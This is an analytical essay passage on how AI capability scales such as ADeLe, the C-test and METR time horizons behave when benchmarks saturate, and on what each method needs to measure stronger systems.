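Suppose systems A and B both solve every item in the ADeLe battery, whose highest level is 5. On harder items, A would solve nothing, while B would solve everything up to level 8 and nothing beyond that. By the tenfold rule, the items at B's limit are a thousand times rarer in human terms than those at A's. But the two systems have given the same answers on the battery, so any method that uses only those answers must give them the same score.

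The score would come largely from the artificial data point that Zhou and colleagues add to every curve, a success rate of zero at level 20. The curve has to fall from 100% at level 5 to 0% at level 20, but the data don't show where. A steep curve that falls at level 7 fits practically as well as one that falls at level 18. A maximum-likelihood fit, which finds the curve that makes the results most probable, would put the drop at 12.5, halfway between the hardest items and the artificial point. If the artificial point were at level 10, both systems would score 7.5, and if it were at level 30, they would score 17.5.

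| System | Score with items up to level 5 | Score after adding items at levels 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 12.5 | 8.5 |

The first score, 12.5, is far too high for both systems. It is also more misleading than a percentage, because a reader who sees 100% knows that the test was too easy, while 12.5 looks like a measurement. It would be accurate to report only that both abilities are above 5.

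No published ADeLe result is this extreme, but abilities above 5 involve the same kind of guesswork. As Zhou and colleagues explain, an ability can exceed 5 because it marks the difficulty at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, so a system that solves 70% of the level-5 items must have an ability above 5. How far above depends on how steeply its curve falls beyond the last data point. A steepness of 1 gives an ability of 5.8, 0.5 gives 6.7, and 0.3 gives 7.8. The published ability charts run up to 8.

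Small changes in the data can greatly change such estimates. If a system solves 93% of items at level 4 and 90% at level 5, a logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 10.6. If it solves 92% at level 4 instead, the crossing moves to level 14.0. The artificial point limits these swings, but it is an assumption and cannot replace results on harder items.

Equal steps would help here. If the steps above level 5 are the same size as those below it, extending the curve by a level or so is reasonable. If the higher steps are larger, success will fall sooner than the curve predicts.

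The C-test has the same problem when its reference machine is too weak. With Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, the hardest certified item is at 190 bits, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve crosses 50% at about 238 bits. Four other examinees also have abilities clearly beyond that item. With Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is well within the range of the items.

METR's estimates also become less reliable near the top of their range. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the collection, shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changed most other models' horizons. Errors in the human times probably also lengthen the strongest models' 50% horizons. METR estimates that correcting for these errors might shorten those horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

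### Adding items without losing old results

Defenders of fixed scales can accept all this and still argue that such scales make saturation much easier to repair. Researchers can add items at levels 6 to 9 to a saturated benchmark instead of replacing it, and leave the existing items where they are on the scale. The old results remain useful, and the demand profiles show which kinds of items are missing.

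This reply is convincing for systems well inside the old range. With a steepness of 1, the natural-science curve for Llama-3.1-405B predicts 6% success at level 7 and 2% at level 8. Zhou and colleagues expect that adding such items would hardly change the scores of older systems, and if the curve is about right, nobody needs to retest those systems.

The old scores of 12.5 for systems A and B, however, are wrong and can be corrected only by testing both systems on the new items. The old results are therefore least useful for the systems that had saturated the battery. Retesting may be impossible by then, since developers withdraw old models. When METR enlarged its task collection, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools.

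METR's experience also shows that a fixed unit doesn't by itself keep old scores fixed. Several models' horizons changed considerably in the January revision, although they were still measured in hours. Extending ADeLe could also change old scores if the new items differed from the old ones in ways that the 18 scales miss.

The profiles help researchers find gaps. Researchers can infer from a score of 100% that they need harder items, but not what should make those items harder. ADeLe can show that a system solves even the hardest logic problems available but still fails many knowledge questions. It can also show which scales, such as verbal expression, have too few hard items, so that readers know to distrust high ability estimates on them.

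The current rubrics, however, give every item at level 5 or above the same label, 5+, so they cannot show gaps above level 5. Within that group, a system's result depends on the mix of items, as an ordinary benchmark score does, which is the problem the levels were meant to solve. Suppose the group contains 100 items at level 5 and 100 at level 7, and system A solves half of them, which gives it an ability of about 5. If someone adds another 200 items at level 7 and A solves none of them, its success rate in the group drops to 25% and its measured ability falls below 5, although A hasn't changed.

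### Telling level 7 from level 8

Zhou and colleagues plan to solve this with a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. Raters would apply it only to items rated 5+ on the current rubric. The researchers prefer this to a single rubric from 0 to 10, which they think would be too hard for even the best human and machine raters to use.

The tenfold rule gives little practical guidance at levels 7 and 8. It implies that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people alive today, can solve an item at level 7, and one in ten million, or about 800 people, can solve one at level 8. No ordinary sample could distinguish the two levels. An item's level would also depend more on how many people have studied the subject than on how difficult the question is. For example, if only 800 people speak a language, a question about it that any child who speaks it could answer would be at level 8.

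The rule eventually requires more people than exist, since the version based on groups defines level 10 by a group of ten billion. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo objects more broadly that any benchmark calibrated with humans or current AI systems "becomes circular, or saturates soon". He co-wrote both ADeLe and the recalibration by Romero and colleagues, so the objection applies to some of his own work.

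Raters who cannot solve an item would have to rely on the wording of the rubric and its anchors. They may overlook a short solution and rate the item too high, or overlook a hidden difficulty and rate it too low. A worked solution would help. ADeLe's published prompt doesn't include one, but people who write hard items by starting from the answer could provide it.

Language models seem to rarely use the top of a rating scale. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), models rated the difficulty of exam questions from 0 to 100. The GPT-5.6 models rarely rated a question as extremely difficult without a rubric. Adding one generally raised their highest ratings to between 86 and 92 and improved their broad difficulty judgements on both sets of questions. Other models benefited less consistently. A good rubric might therefore also spread out the ratings above level 5. However,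 the researchers could compare the ratings with the questions' measured difficulty, which would be impossible for level-7 and level-8 items until someone began to solve them.

Confusing the two levels would do limited harm. Suppose system C solves everything up to level 7 and system D everything up to level 8, but raters can't distinguish level-7 items from level-8 items and label them at random. If there are equally many of each, C solves half the items under each label and D solves them all. C's curve is flatter than it should be, but its midpoint is still 7.5, and D's is still 8.5. A consistent error would shift the scores, but D would still score higher because it solves items that C fails.

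Unequal steps would not make the extended scale saturate again either. If each step on the second rubric were twice as large as a step on the first, level 8 would no longer represent twice the ability of level 4, so the extended scale would not be a ratio scale, but it would still separate A from B. To rank strong systems, researchers need items that some of those systems fail and answers that someone can check. They need accurate levels to say how far apart the systems are, and equal steps and a true zero to say that one is twice as able as another.

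An ordinary benchmark can also separate A from B if its designers add hard enough questions. ADeLe's advantage is that weaker systems' scores remain comparable afterwards, provided that the second rubric correctly continues the scale of the first. This is not guaranteed, because raters would apply the second rubric only to items already rated 5+. A level-6 item that the first rater wrongly rated 4 would therefore stay at 4.

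### What each method needs next

ADeLe needs harder items, a tested second rubric, and raters who can apply it. Researchers would also have to run the strongest systems again. Scales fitted to many models, such as ECI, don't need a rubric or raters, but they need new benchmarks that the best models partly solve.

Extending the C-test requires longer rules and a reference machine that can follow them. The machines used so far are small enough to run on a single modest graphics processor, so a much stronger one could be used. Generating and certifying the items is also mostly automatic, so the C-test is the easiest of the methods to extend, at least for sequences.

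METR needs people to attempt its tasks, and longer tasks take more of their time. If METR raised the upper end of its range from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, models would take about 14 months to get from the old limit to the new one at the doubling time of 131 days that it estimated for models since 2023. At the 89 days it estimated for models since 2024, they would take less than ten months. If four people attempted each 160-hour task, each task would require 640 hours of work, and 30 such tasks would require about ten years of one person's full-time work.

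*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* urges METR to add more long tasks and calls the problem "easy to fix". METR staff replied that several researcher-years had already gone into an incomplete set of human completion times, and that money was not the only obstacle. One respondent predicted that the difficulty of building and timing tasks will grow exponentially while the results become less valid, partly because most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained.

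The same reply lists cheaper alternatives, such as training AI judges to estimate task lengths or using data from real work. It adds that many of the new measures would not be in human hours. METR may therefore have to give up its ratio scale to keep measuring the strongest systems.
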